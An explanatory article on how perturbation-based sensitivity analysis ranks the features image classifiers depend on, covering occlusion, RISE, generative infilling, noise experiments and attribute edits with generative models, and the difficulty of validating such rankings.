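# Validating feature-importance rankings from perturbation-based sensitivity analysis of image classifiers

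## What does it mean to rank features by perturbing images?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each category in a fixed list. Perturbation-based sensitivity analysis tests which parts or properties of the picture those numbers depend on. An experimenter changes one thing in the picture, runs the classifier again and records how much the number for one category changes. The experimenter then repeats this for other parts and properties and ranks them by the size of the change. People commonly read this as a ranking of what matters to the classifier's output, and validating the ranking means checking whether that reading is correct.

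### Hiding a beak

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) perturbed images under controlled conditions to test a classifier that names bird species. They rendered 50 artificial species by computer, each with its own combination of five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail). Because they controlled the rendering, they could produce the same bird in the same scene without its beak. They then compared the classifier's output on the two images.

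The number that the classifier gives to a class for an image is the classifier score. It may be a probability, between 0 and 1, or a logit, which is the raw value before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. A feature is whatever the experimenter changes and ranks, in this case a body part. The deliberate change is a perturbation, and the effect is the change in classifier score that it causes on one image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the simplest version for an image x and a region p as

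effect of p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced),

where f is the classifier score. With the subtraction in that order, a drop in the score gives a positive effect. Here are some invented numbers for one bird, with the logit of the correct species as the score:

| Part removed | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Beak | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Eyes | 9.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
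| Tail | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Feet | 9.0 | 9.3 | −0.3 |

The wings rank first and the beak second. The feet rank last if the sign of the change in the logit counts, but the tail ranks last if only the size does. Hesse and colleagues treat a part as unimportant when removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%, which is 0.45 here. Under their rule, both the tail and the feet would be unimportant, and the order between them would mean little.

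### Five choices behind every ranking

The table describes the classifier only for a particular choice of features, perturbation and baseline, reference image, recorded output, and aggregation rule. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reduced 26 published explanation methods to three decisions (how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise each feature's influence) and recombined them to build more than 60 new methods. For images, it also helps to treat the features and the reference image as separate decisions, since either can change the ranking.

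The ranking can include only features from the chosen list. Hesse and colleagues wanted the most fine-grained parts that still had an everyday one-word name and were attached to the bird's body. The ranking also depends on how finely the bird is divided. If each wing accounted for half of the 4.0 in the table, treating the left and right wings as separate features would rank the beak first. Real photographs don't come with a list of parts, so masking algorithms divide them into regions. With an image-editing model, the feature can instead be a named attribute such as wing colour. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes image pairs meant to show the same bird before and after one such change.

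Removing a beak from an image also means putting something in its place, called the baseline. A renderer can draw the bird's head without the beak, but a photograph does not record what is behind it. The experimenter cannot leave a hole, because convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, need an unbroken grid of pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, list the usual fillings as black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred version of the region, and see no clear justification for treating any of them as a good stand-in for absence. For a named attribute, the baseline is another state of the same attribute, such as dark wings in place of pale ones.

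A feature's effect is the difference between the classifier's score for the edited image and its score for a reference image. When the edit is a black patch on a photograph, the reference is clearly the photograph. The choice is less obvious when a generative model does the editing, because the model may first have to reconstruct the photograph, and the classifier may score the reconstruction differently. Suppose the photograph scores 9.0, the reconstruction 8.2, and the reconstruction with an altered beak 7.9. The beak's effect is 1.1 if measured from the photograph but 0.3 if measured from the reconstruction, and the 0.8 gap is reconstruction error.

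The choice of recorded output matters because the same change in logit can produce very different changes in probability. In a classifier with only two species, perturbing a bird's beak might lower the correct species' logit from 9.0 to 6.5 and leave the other species' logit unchanged. If the other logit is 2.0, the probability of the correct species falls from 0.999 to 0.989. If it is 7.0, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.38. Measured by probability, the beak looks negligible in the first case and decisive in the second, although the logit falls by 2.5 in both. Covert and colleagues also include methods that record the model's loss, a measure of its error. When the loss is calculated against the true label, the ranking reflects how much each feature helps the classifier to be right, rather than how much it changes the classifier's score.

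Finally, an aggregation rule combines a feature's effects on many images into one importance score. For example, on four bird images, removing the beak might have effects of +3, +3, −3 and −3 on the classifier's score, while removing the tail has an effect of +1 each time. The signed mean and the median are both 0 for the beak and 1 for the tail, so either rule ranks the tail first. The mean absolute value is 3 for the beak and 1 for the tail, which reverses the order. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the signed mean measures whether a feature pushes the classifier's score in a consistent direction, while the mean absolute value measures how much it moves the score in either direction.

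### Rankings of features, rankings of methods

A feature ranking can describe one image or a whole dataset. Covert and colleagues call the explanation of a single prediction local and the explanation of a model's behaviour across a whole dataset global. A dataset ranking may not match the ranking for any individual image. Suppose that on half the images the effects are 5 for the beak, 3 for the eyes and 0 for the wings, and on the other half they are 5 for the wings, 3 for the eyes and 0 for the beak. The averages are 2.5 for the beak, 3 for the eyes and 2.5 for the wings, so the eyes rank first for the dataset but second on every image.

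Ranking features, such as wings above beak, is also different from ranking attribution methods, which are procedures that give each pixel or region of an image an importance score. This distinction causes more confusion in the literature because the same experiments are used for both. Much of the work on evaluation ranks methods. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes insertion and deletion curves as the standard benchmarks for attribution quality. These curves track the classifier's score as pixels are added or removed in order of claimed importance, and the results are used to rank methods.

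Hesse and colleagues use both kinds of ranking in one calculation. They remove each part in turn to get a ranking of the parts, ask an attribution method for its own scores for the same parts, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two, a number that is 1 when the orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaging over N test images and rescaling to run from 0 to 1 gives the method's mark:

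SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) × (sum of the N correlations).

SD stands for single deletion. If a method swapped the wings and the beak in the table above and got the rest right, its correlation on that bird would be 0.9 and its score 0.95. *FunnyBirds* assessed 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method with this and other protocols. The calculation treats the removal ranking as correct, so a high score is evidence that the attribution method agrees with removal, but not that removal finds the features that matter. *FunnyBirds* puts "ground-truth" in quotation marks and states the assumption behind it, a hypothetical simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real classifier may not do.

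### Local and global sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, is much older than efforts to explain neural networks. It grew out of the statistical design of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, and engineers, economists and environmental modellers use it. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. The analyst treats the model as a function, varies its inputs and records its output, without needing to know how the model computes it. Local sensitivity analysis examines a single point in the space of possible inputs and holds everything else constant, for example by removing the beak from one image of a bird. Global sensitivity analysis varies the inputs together and treats them as random quantities with probability distributions,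 though it has no single agreed definition. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024), which tries such methods on a digit classifier, warns that sensitivity methods can produce different rankings for the same model.

The usual dataset ranking is global in Covert and colleagues' sense, because it covers the whole dataset, but each effect in it is local, because only one feature changes at a time. Suppose the classifier can identify a species from either the beak or the tail. Removing just one of them has almost no effect on any image, because the other is enough. Averaging over ten thousand images then gives a very precise estimate that is still close to zero. Only removing both parts together would show that the classifier depends on them. Scholbeck and colleagues report a long-standing criticism of one-factor-at-a-time methods, which is that they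 leave important areas of the input space unexplored.

### The validation problem

Anyone who can run a classifier can measure exactly how hiding a feature, such as a bird's beak, changes the output, and can repeat the measurement as often as they like. The resulting ranking is hard to validate because nobody has a list of the features the classifier really uses, in order of importance, to compare it with. Having every weight in the network does not solve this problem. As Hesse and colleagues point out, the model is already a perfect causal description of itself, but it is too complex for a person to understand. An explanation has to simplify the model, and there is no correct simplification on record to check it against.

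According to *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), the quality of attribution methods is hard to assess because of this lack of ground truth. Scholbeck and colleagues go further and argue that machine learning has no definition of ground-truth importance, so methods with different notions of importance often produce scores that can't be compared. Researchers want to establish faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does, but they have to approach it indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text rather than images, notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

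In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of faithfulness should not consider plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. If people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. An ornithologist could find the bird ranking sensible because it has wings and beak at the top and feet at the bottom, which fits how ornithologists tell species apart. But the classifier might be responding to the branches that one species happens to perch on, and in that case the faithful ranking would put the branches first and would look wrong to the ornithologist.

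Showing that people do better work with an explanation also doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model reached its output. Because any simplification will fail somewhere, they propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is strictly faithful. That seems right for feature rankings too, but it still requires a way to measure faithfulness.

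### Distribution shift

There is a more mechanical reason to distrust an effect. Distribution shift is the difference between the perturbed images and the images on which the classifier's developers trained it, and it can change the output by itself. Jain and colleagues blacked out scattered patches of a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified the result as a crossword puzzle. It made errors of this sort whether they removed the most relevant regions, the least relevant or random ones. A grid of black squares does look something like a crossword, so the output is not absurd, but the fall in the flatworm score then reflects the black squares at least as much as the missing pieces of flatworm. The consequences are less comic in medicine. *Missingness Bias in Feature Attribution Explanations*

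*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking non-critical regions of medical images pushes a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour remains visible.

How much this matters depends partly on the purpose of the ranking. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) argues that explanations built from out-of-distribution images are invalid because they describe the model where its behaviour is irrelevant. Scholbeck and colleagues see some justification for including such images when diagnosing a model, since the model does produce those outputs, but they doubt the value of an explanation that reflects no real-world phenomenon. The classifier's response to black patches is relevant to someone worried about stickers on a camera lens. If the goal is to learn how it recognises ordinary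 birds, that response is irrelevant, and an effect of 2.5 is hard to interpret because it mixes the effects of the missing beak and the strange patch in unknown proportions.

Hesse and colleagues addressed the mixture during training. They added birds with missing parts to the training set and, for each incomplete bird, counted every species that shares the remaining parts as an equally correct answer. A beakless bird therefore resembled images the classifier had been trained on. This remedy requires control over training, so a researcher who receives a finished classifier cannot use it.

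## How are regions of real photographs perturbed and ranked?

A photograph doesn't come with a list of its parts, so researchers usually divide it into small regions without regard to what they show, measure each region's effect on the classifier, and then work out which regions belong to a part such as a bird's beak. The methods differ in the shape of the regions, how many they remove at once, and what they replace them with.

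### Sliding a patch across the picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network was locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. They moved a grey square over the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

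This procedure is known as occlusion, and it has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph, which serves as the reference image, and note the score for the class of interest.
2. Put a square patch in the top left corner, replacing the pixels under it with a baseline such as grey.
3. Run the classifier again, subtract the new score from the old one, and write the difference down at the position of the patch's centre.
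4. Move the patch along by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has covered the whole picture.

The outcome is a grid of effects, which the experimenter stretches to the size of the photograph and displays as a heatmap.

For the 224 × 224 pixel images that many classifiers take, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used a patch 29 pixels wide and a stride of 3. This gives (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions along each side, so one heatmap takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs of the classifier, plus one for the intact photograph. A stride of 1 would take 196 × 196 = 38,416 runs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) ran occlusion with a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8, which gives only 441 positions. Computing time is still a constraint. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*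 (2026) describes masking at every pixel with patches of three sizes (3, 17 and 65 pixels) and averaging the three drops in score. This took around two hours per image across 60 model variants, which was too slow for one of the planned analyses.

The three patch sizes are meant to capture both fine and coarse detail. A 3-pixel patch hides too little of a beak to affect the classifier's output much, while a 65-pixel patch may hide the beak, the eye and some sky together. A large patch also blurs the map. A 29-pixel patch centred ten pixels outside the beak still covers part of it, and the procedure assigns the resulting drop in output to a background pixel.

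A larger problem is that occlusion tests each patch only with the rest of the photograph visible. As Sarpong and Commey point out, this ignores all the other combinations of features. Like any one-at-a-time method, occlusion therefore misses parts that can substitute for each other.

### Hiding half the picture at random

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, deals with this by hiding many regions at once. It covers about half of the photograph with a random mask, records the classifier score, and repeats this thousands of times with new masks. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the expected score given that the pixel is visible, and estimate it as

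importance of pixel λ ≈ (1 / pN) × sum over all N masks of [score under the mask × mask value at λ].

The mask value is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a hidden one, and p is the probability of keeping a pixel. Masks that hide pixel λ add nothing to the sum, and about pN of the N masks keep it, so the result is roughly the average score over the masks that leave λ visible. Covert and colleagues interpret it the same way. Unlike occlusion, RISE doesn't subtract anything from the intact photograph's score.

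Suppose a classifier gives a species a score of 0.9 whenever it can see the beak or the tail, and 0.1 when it can see neither. The feet make no difference. If each part stays visible half the time, the two methods give:

| Part | Occlusion: effect of hiding it alone | RISE: mean score when it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tail | 0 | 0.9 |
| Feet | 0 | 0.7 |

Occlusion can't distinguish the three parts. RISE ranks the beak and the tail above the feet because some of its masks hide the tail, so the classifier has only the beak to use. The feet still get 0.7 because, when they are visible, at least one of the other two parts is also visible three times out of four. A RISE value therefore means little unless it is compared with the values of other pixels.

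Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability one half. They enlarge the grid smoothly to more than the size of the photograph, which gives the mask soft edges and values between 0 and 1, and crop it at a random offset. Switching every pixel on or off separately would allow 2^50,176 masks for a 224 × 224 image, and they warn that small scattered changes in pixels can cause large swings in the score. The coarse grid still allows 2^49 patterns, of which they sampled 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

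Sampling so few of the possible masks makes the map noisy. One reason is that the masks that keep the beak will, by chance, keep the tail slightly more or less often than they should. The formula adds more noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel instead of the actual number. Suppose 50 of 100 masks are expected to keep a pixel that has no influence, and the score is 0.7 under every mask. If 55 masks happen to keep that pixel, its importance is 55 × 0.7 / 50 = 0.77, while a pixel that only 45 masks keep gets 0.63. Both should be 0.70. With 8,000 masks, the typical error from this source falls to about 1% of the score. That is too small to matter when parts differ as much as the beak and the feet do above, but it can change the order of parts that are nearly equal. Both kinds of error shrink with the square root of the number of masks, so halving them takes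 four times as many runs.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps, especially when objects vary in size, and show failures in which the map highlights the right features but leaves background noise around them. Averages over a dataset are much steadier. For ResNet-50 on one dataset, the highest point of the map fell inside a human-drawn box around the object 88.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points over three runs. This is good evidence about the method's average performance, but it doesn't show that the ranking of regions in any one photograph would stay the same with a new set of masks.

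### Filling the hole with something plausible

Sliding a patch and masking at random both leave artificial-looking gaps, and the classifier may react to the gaps themselves. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, while greying out pieces of the background and leaving the car in view lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the classifier relies more on the background than on the car.

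An alternative is to fill the removed region with plausible content from a generative model. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) did this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* to find which parts of an image would most change the classifier's decision if they were hidden from it. Doing this properly means averaging over everything that could plausibly have been there, and a generative model can supply samples. Agarwal and Nguyen inserted a ready-made inpainter, a network that fills in missing parts of pictures, into three existing methods and left most of each method unchanged. In the sliding-patch version, the inpainter fills the square at every position, and the classifier scores the completed picture.

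Generated fillings changed the classifier's output less than grey patches did. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel patch over 1,000 photographs. When the patch lay outside the box around the object, a grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and a generated filling changed it by 0.04.

They also tested robustness, meaning how much a heatmap changes when a setting that shouldn't matter is altered. For the sliding patch, they varied the patch size from 5 to 53 pixels. For LIME, they varied the random seed. LIME hides random sets of superpixels (irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and fits a simple model to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. Their third method grows a mask over the photograph until the class probability falls to chance, and they varied the mask's resolution. Agarwal and Nguyen give the exact results in *Explaining an image classifier’s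 decisions using generative models*, a supplement to the main paper. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between heatmaps of the same photograph, over 1,000 photographs from each of two datasets. ImageNet consists mostly of pictures of objects and Places365 of scenes. "Plain" means grey for the first three rows and blur for the last.

| Method and what varied | ImageNet, plain | ImageNet, generated | Places365, plain | Places365, generated |
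|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, five patch sizes | 0.404 | 0.317 | 0.452 | 0.332 |
| LIME with 50 superpixels, five seeds | 0.573 | 0.667 | 0.594 | 0.722 |
| LIME with 150 superpixels, five seeds | 0.155 | 0.379 | 0.201 | 0.511 |
| Growing mask, three resolutions | 0.522 | 0.698 | 0.483 | 0.618 |

Generated fillings made LIME and the growing mask more consistent, but made the sliding patch less so. Agarwal and Nguyen call the sliding-patch results "on par" because the standard deviations on ImageNet are high (0.26 and 0.21). But those figures describe how much photographs differ from one another, and averages over 1,000 photographs are accurate to about 0.01, so the fall of 0.09 in Spearman correlation is probably real. On two other measures, which compare the heatmaps as pictures, the generated version of the sliding patch did better (0.781 against 0.698 on one of them). This may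 be because a realistic filling leaves most of the background with effects very close to zero. The heatmaps then look alike, but the order of the near-zero pixels is close to random, and Spearman correlation counts every pixel's rank. The Spearman figures are the relevant ones for someone who wants a ranking rather than a picture.

Even the better correlations are not high. With 150 superpixels and generated fillings, two runs of LIME on ImageNet that differ only in the random seed rank the superpixels in orders that correlate at 0.379. High consistency also wouldn't show that the rankings are faithful, since a procedure that drew the same heatmap for every photograph would get a perfect score of 1.

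Unlike a grey patch, a generated filling can restore what the experimenter removed. If the rest of a bird's head makes it obvious that a beak belongs in the gap, a good inpainter draws one, so the score hardly changes and the beak appears not to matter. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) point out this problem in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* and propose fillings that are as unrelated to the original content as possible while still looking like real data. They tested the idea only on handwritten digits, which are very different from photographs of birds.

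Inpainters also have trouble with large backgrounds. Agarwal and Nguyen had theirs fill in the backgrounds around 50 birds from the birds alone, which it had not been trained to do, and it added feathers and beaks. Using it to measure the effect of the whole background would therefore mean comparing the original photograph with one that contains extra bird parts. The inpainter worked well when it removed the bird and extended the background instead. Later users have mostly removed only objects or parts. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that remove tumours or replace lesions with healthy tissue.

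### From a heatmap to named parts

A heatmap ranks individual pixels, but people usually want to know how important each part of an image is, such as a beak or the background. Human annotators or a separate network can draw a segmentation mask, which records which pixels belong to each part. The experimenter uses the mask to group the heatmap's values by part, then combines each group into one number.

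How to combine them is a real decision. Suppose a photograph divides into equal square cells, and occlusion gives these invented effects:

| Region | Cells | Effect per cell | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 150 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Beak | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The background ranks above the beak by sum, 0.30 to 0.20, but the beak's mean is 25 times higher. The sum favours large regions because it adds up the effects across the whole region. The mean measures effect per unit area, so it favours small regions with concentrated effects.

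The sum and the mean are also sensitive to different errors. If distribution shift adds 0.001 to every cell's effect, it could account for half of the background's sum but only 0.004 of the beak's 0.20. Agarwal and Nguyen found that grey patches lowered the score even when they were nowhere near the object, which suggests that errors of this kind are common. The mean depends on where the annotator draws the outline. If the outline includes four extra cells with no effect, the beak's mean halves to 0.025, while its sum stays at 0.20. With RISE, the sum is even less reliable, because irrelevant pixels don't score zero. In the earlier example, 150 background cells at 0.7 add up to 105, while four beak cells at 0.9 add up to 3.6. The experimenter therefore has to subtract the value of an irrelevant pixel from each cell before summing.

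Neither rule measures the effect of removing a whole region. Cell effects add up to the region's effect only if the classifier responds to each cell independently, which is a poor assumption for backgrounds. Hiding one square of sea, for example, has little effect when 149 other squares still show sea.

An alternative is to hide the whole part at once. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) describes blacking out 105 named parts of everyday objects, using their outlines, and recording how much the score for the object's class drops. Doors and wheels ranked as the most important parts of cars. Zeiler and Fergus had also found a network most sensitive to the wheel in one of their car photographs. Hiding the whole part ranks named parts directly, with no need to choose between sum and mean, but it preserves the part's shape, so a wheel-shaped black area under a car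 is still fairly good evidence of a wheel.

### Adding noise to foregrounds and backgrounds

The largest of these experiments on whole regions used noise instead of a patch. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck. Crowd workers outlined the object in each photograph and marked 18 attributes, including beaks, wings and wheels. The researchers trained only a new final layer on each of a range of pretrained networks, and every network then classified more than 90% of the test photographs correctly.

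They then added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. The noise leaves the content partly visible, so this measures sensitivity to corruption and not to absence. They used seven noise levels and ten random draws per level on roughly 5,000 test photographs, or 350,000 trials per model. Accuracy served as the recorded output, and they summarised each model by its relative foreground sensitivity:

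RFS = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy foreground) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is there because a model that is nearly always right, or nearly always wrong, has little room for a gap. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with a noisy background and 0.60 with a noisy foreground, and another scores 0.98 and 0.90. The first has the wider gap, 0.20 against 0.08, but its RFS is 0.33 and the second model's is 0.67. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more damage.

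On average the models were more sensitive to noise in the foreground, but for images of ships they were often more sensitive to noise in the background than on the ship itself. The paper is inconsistent about which other class shows this pattern, naming cats in the text and birds in a caption. Using heatmaps from a gradient-based method, Moayeri and colleagues found that models relied on water and coasts to recognise ships, and on twigs and branches to recognise birds.

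RFS also varied with the type of network. It was lowest for ResNets that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the network. Greying out the background entirely also badly hurt these networks' performance, so their low RFS is less likely to be an artifact of using noise. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches that can all influence one another, became relatively more sensitive to the foreground as the noise increased, while ResNets stayed roughly constant. Some transformers scored below ResNets at low noise but not at high noise, so the comparison depends partly on the noise level.

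Adding the same noise to every pixel puts more total noise into a larger region, much as a sum over pixels gives a larger region more weight. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the total noise strength equal in both regions. The trends were nearly identical, though the differences between classes shrank slightly. This check takes little extra work, and anyone ranking regions of unequal size could use it.

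In the supplement to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, the researchers also greyed out attributes one at a time. Accuracy fell by less than 1% for most combinations of model and attribute, and the largest average drop was about 3.5%. They conclude that the attributes people find informative are not very important to deep classifiers. I think that conclusion is too strong, because the design would tend to produce small drops in any case.

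Accuracy changes only when the classifier's top answer changes, so the score can fall a lot without affecting accuracy. Greying out one attribute also leaves its outline and all the other attributes in place, so a truck with its wheels greyed out still looks like a truck.

### Networks that learn the ranking

The older methods remain in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, includes occlusion, LIME and RISE. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes occlusion-based methods as generally faithful but slow. Much of the recent work aims to be as faithful but faster.

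*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the explainer, to produce a heatmap for each photograph. During training, the procedure averages the heatmap within each square of a grid and ranks the squares by these averages. It then removes squares from the photograph in that order, or adds them to a blank image, and runs the classifier on the results. The explainer is trained to make the class probability fall quickly when squares are removed and rise quickly when they are added. Ranking the squares by sum or by mean gives the same order because they are all the same size, whereas the two orders can differ for named parts, which vary in size.

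Sorting makes this training difficult because neural networks learn by small adjustments, and a small change in a heatmap usually leaves the order of the squares unchanged, which gives the network nothing to learn from. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict order with a soft one, in which a square can be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second. Small changes in the heatmap then produce small changes in what is removed. They also vary the grid at random, between 7 and 28 squares per side. They avoid ranking single pixels because the explainer could learn to exploit the classifier's pixel-level weaknesses.

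Once trained, the explainer takes 0.016 seconds per photograph on one graphics card, while a method that searches for the best order separately for each image takes 13.6 seconds. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer, the explainer beat all eight comparison methods on the removal score, but on the insertion score it came behind a method that deletes groups of patches. With three extra rounds of adjustment on each photograph, it had the best results on both scores, but the time rose to about half a second.

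The explainer was trained on these scores, so good results on them are less surprising than they would be for other methods, though Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on other measures. They describe removal and insertion scores as proxies that are sensitive to the baseline and to how pixels are removed. The explainer is fast, but each new classifier needs a newly trained one and representative training images, which may not be available for a proprietary system.

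## How do generated images rank named attributes?

A black patch over a dog hides both its colour and its shape, so it can't show which of the two the classifier depends on. A generative model can darken the fur without changing the shape. The experimenter lists the attributes to test, such as fur colour or makeup, starts with a photograph or a generated image, and produces a second version in which one attribute is different. The resulting changes in the classifier's output can be combined across many images to rank the attributes, in the same way as for image regions.

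A generative model may fail to make the requested change or may change other things as well, whereas a patch changes exactly the pixels it covers. A ranking based on generated images therefore depends on the edits as well as on the classifier.

### Moving along a direction

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. On real photographs, the classifier wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and on 12.3% of those without. Makeup may not be the cause of this difference, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as hair length. To find out whether it is, the researchers tried to generate pairs of faces that differ only in makeup.

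Their generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It turns a list of 128 numbers, called a latent code, into a face. To find how these codes represent makeup, they trained another network to estimate a picture's latent code and applied it to 800 photographs with heavy makeup and 800 without. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups of codes. The makeup direction is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1. Adding it to a code should put makeup on the face, and subtracting it should take makeup off.

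For a direction d, the score sensitivity is

S(d) = average over latent codes z of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))],

where G is the generator and f is the classifier score for smiling, between 0 and 1. The reference image is the unedited generated face G(z), so there is no photograph to reconstruct.

S is a signed mean, so opposite effects on different faces cancel. It can therefore be close to zero even when the classifier is sensitive to the difference between the two images, although Denton and colleagues state that this happens only when the classifier is insensitive to it. They mention the mean absolute change in a footnote but consider it less relevant to systematic bias. The signed mean is reasonable for a bias audit, because consistently detecting fewer smiles on bearded faces is a different problem from responding to beards inconsistently, but it is a poor choice for ranking how much each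 attribute matters.

They found that the smiling score changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved along a direction. The effects were larger, and differed more between attributes, on faces whose scores started between 0.3 and 0.7. Faces the classifier is already confident about would therefore produce smaller effects and smaller gaps between attributes in the ranking. The researchers also counted how often the classifier's answer flipped, with separate counts for "not smiling" to "smiling" and the reverse so that flips in opposite directions didn't cancel out.

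### Searching for the most damaging edit

Denton and colleagues needed labelled photographs to find each direction. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses text instead of labels. The user types an attribute, such as "eyeglasses". CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, turns "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face" into lists of numbers, and the system converts the difference between them into a direction for StyleGAN. StyleGAN is a GAN whose internal settings control different visual properties fairly independently.

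The system doesn't move a fixed distance along this direction. For each image, it searches for the distance that pushes the classifier furthest towards the opposite answer. One penalty in the search preserves the general structure of the picture. Another preserves the property that the classifier is supposed to detect, so a search against an eyeglasses classifier may thicken the eyebrows but should leave the glasses alone. A cap on the distance keeps the image from falling apart. The importance score of an attribute is

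h = average over images of |f(x) − f(x̂)|,

where x is the original generated image and x̂ is the image that the search ends with.

This search estimates roughly the largest effect an attribute can have on the classifier within the cap, whereas Denton and colleagues measured the effect of a fixed step. The two methods can rank attributes differently if one attribute has a steady, moderate effect and another has a large effect only in an extreme form. The search also needs derivatives of the classifier's output, so it doesn't work on a classifier that returns only its predictions.

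Luo and colleagues found that a cat-and-dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are common in cats and rare in dogs. An eyeglasses classifier was unusually sensitive to bushy eyebrows.

The experimenters tested the method on classifiers they had deliberately biased. For one age classifier, they assembled 10,000 pictures of young people with bangs (hair over the forehead), 10,000 of older people without bangs, and only 100 each of young people without bangs and older people with them. Whether a person had bangs therefore predicted the age label in 99% of the training pictures. The method ranked bangs first, and it also ranked the planted attribute first in other deliberately biased classifiers. This is good evidence that the method can find a dominant attribute, but it doesn't validate the order of the remaining attributes, because the experimenters had no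 known ranking for those.

A second comparison suggests some caution about the lower ranks. Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled pictures to edit 15 specific attributes. Bangs again ranked first, but the other attributes scored lower than before. They think this is because AttGAN separates the attributes better. If so, the original scores for those other attributes were partly due to unintended changes to the picture.

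### Rewriting the caption

Generators trained on faces can't edit street scenes or wildlife. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits ordinary ImageNet photographs by changing their captions. An image-captioning model first describes the photograph. A language model then rewrites one element of the caption, which may be the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a photograph might become a painting). Finally, Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, edits the photograph to match the new caption. In one example, changing the leaves around a monkey from green to orange changed a classifier's answer from "howler monkey" with 98% confidence to "gorilla" with 75%.

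To train the language model, the researchers collected about 600 sample edits from GPT-3.5. They discarded edits too similar in meaning to the correct label, because turning a dog into a cat would make "cat" the right answer. They tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise from context. The table gives the percentage of correct top answers.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Reconstructions | Random word changed | Targeted edits |
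|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 |

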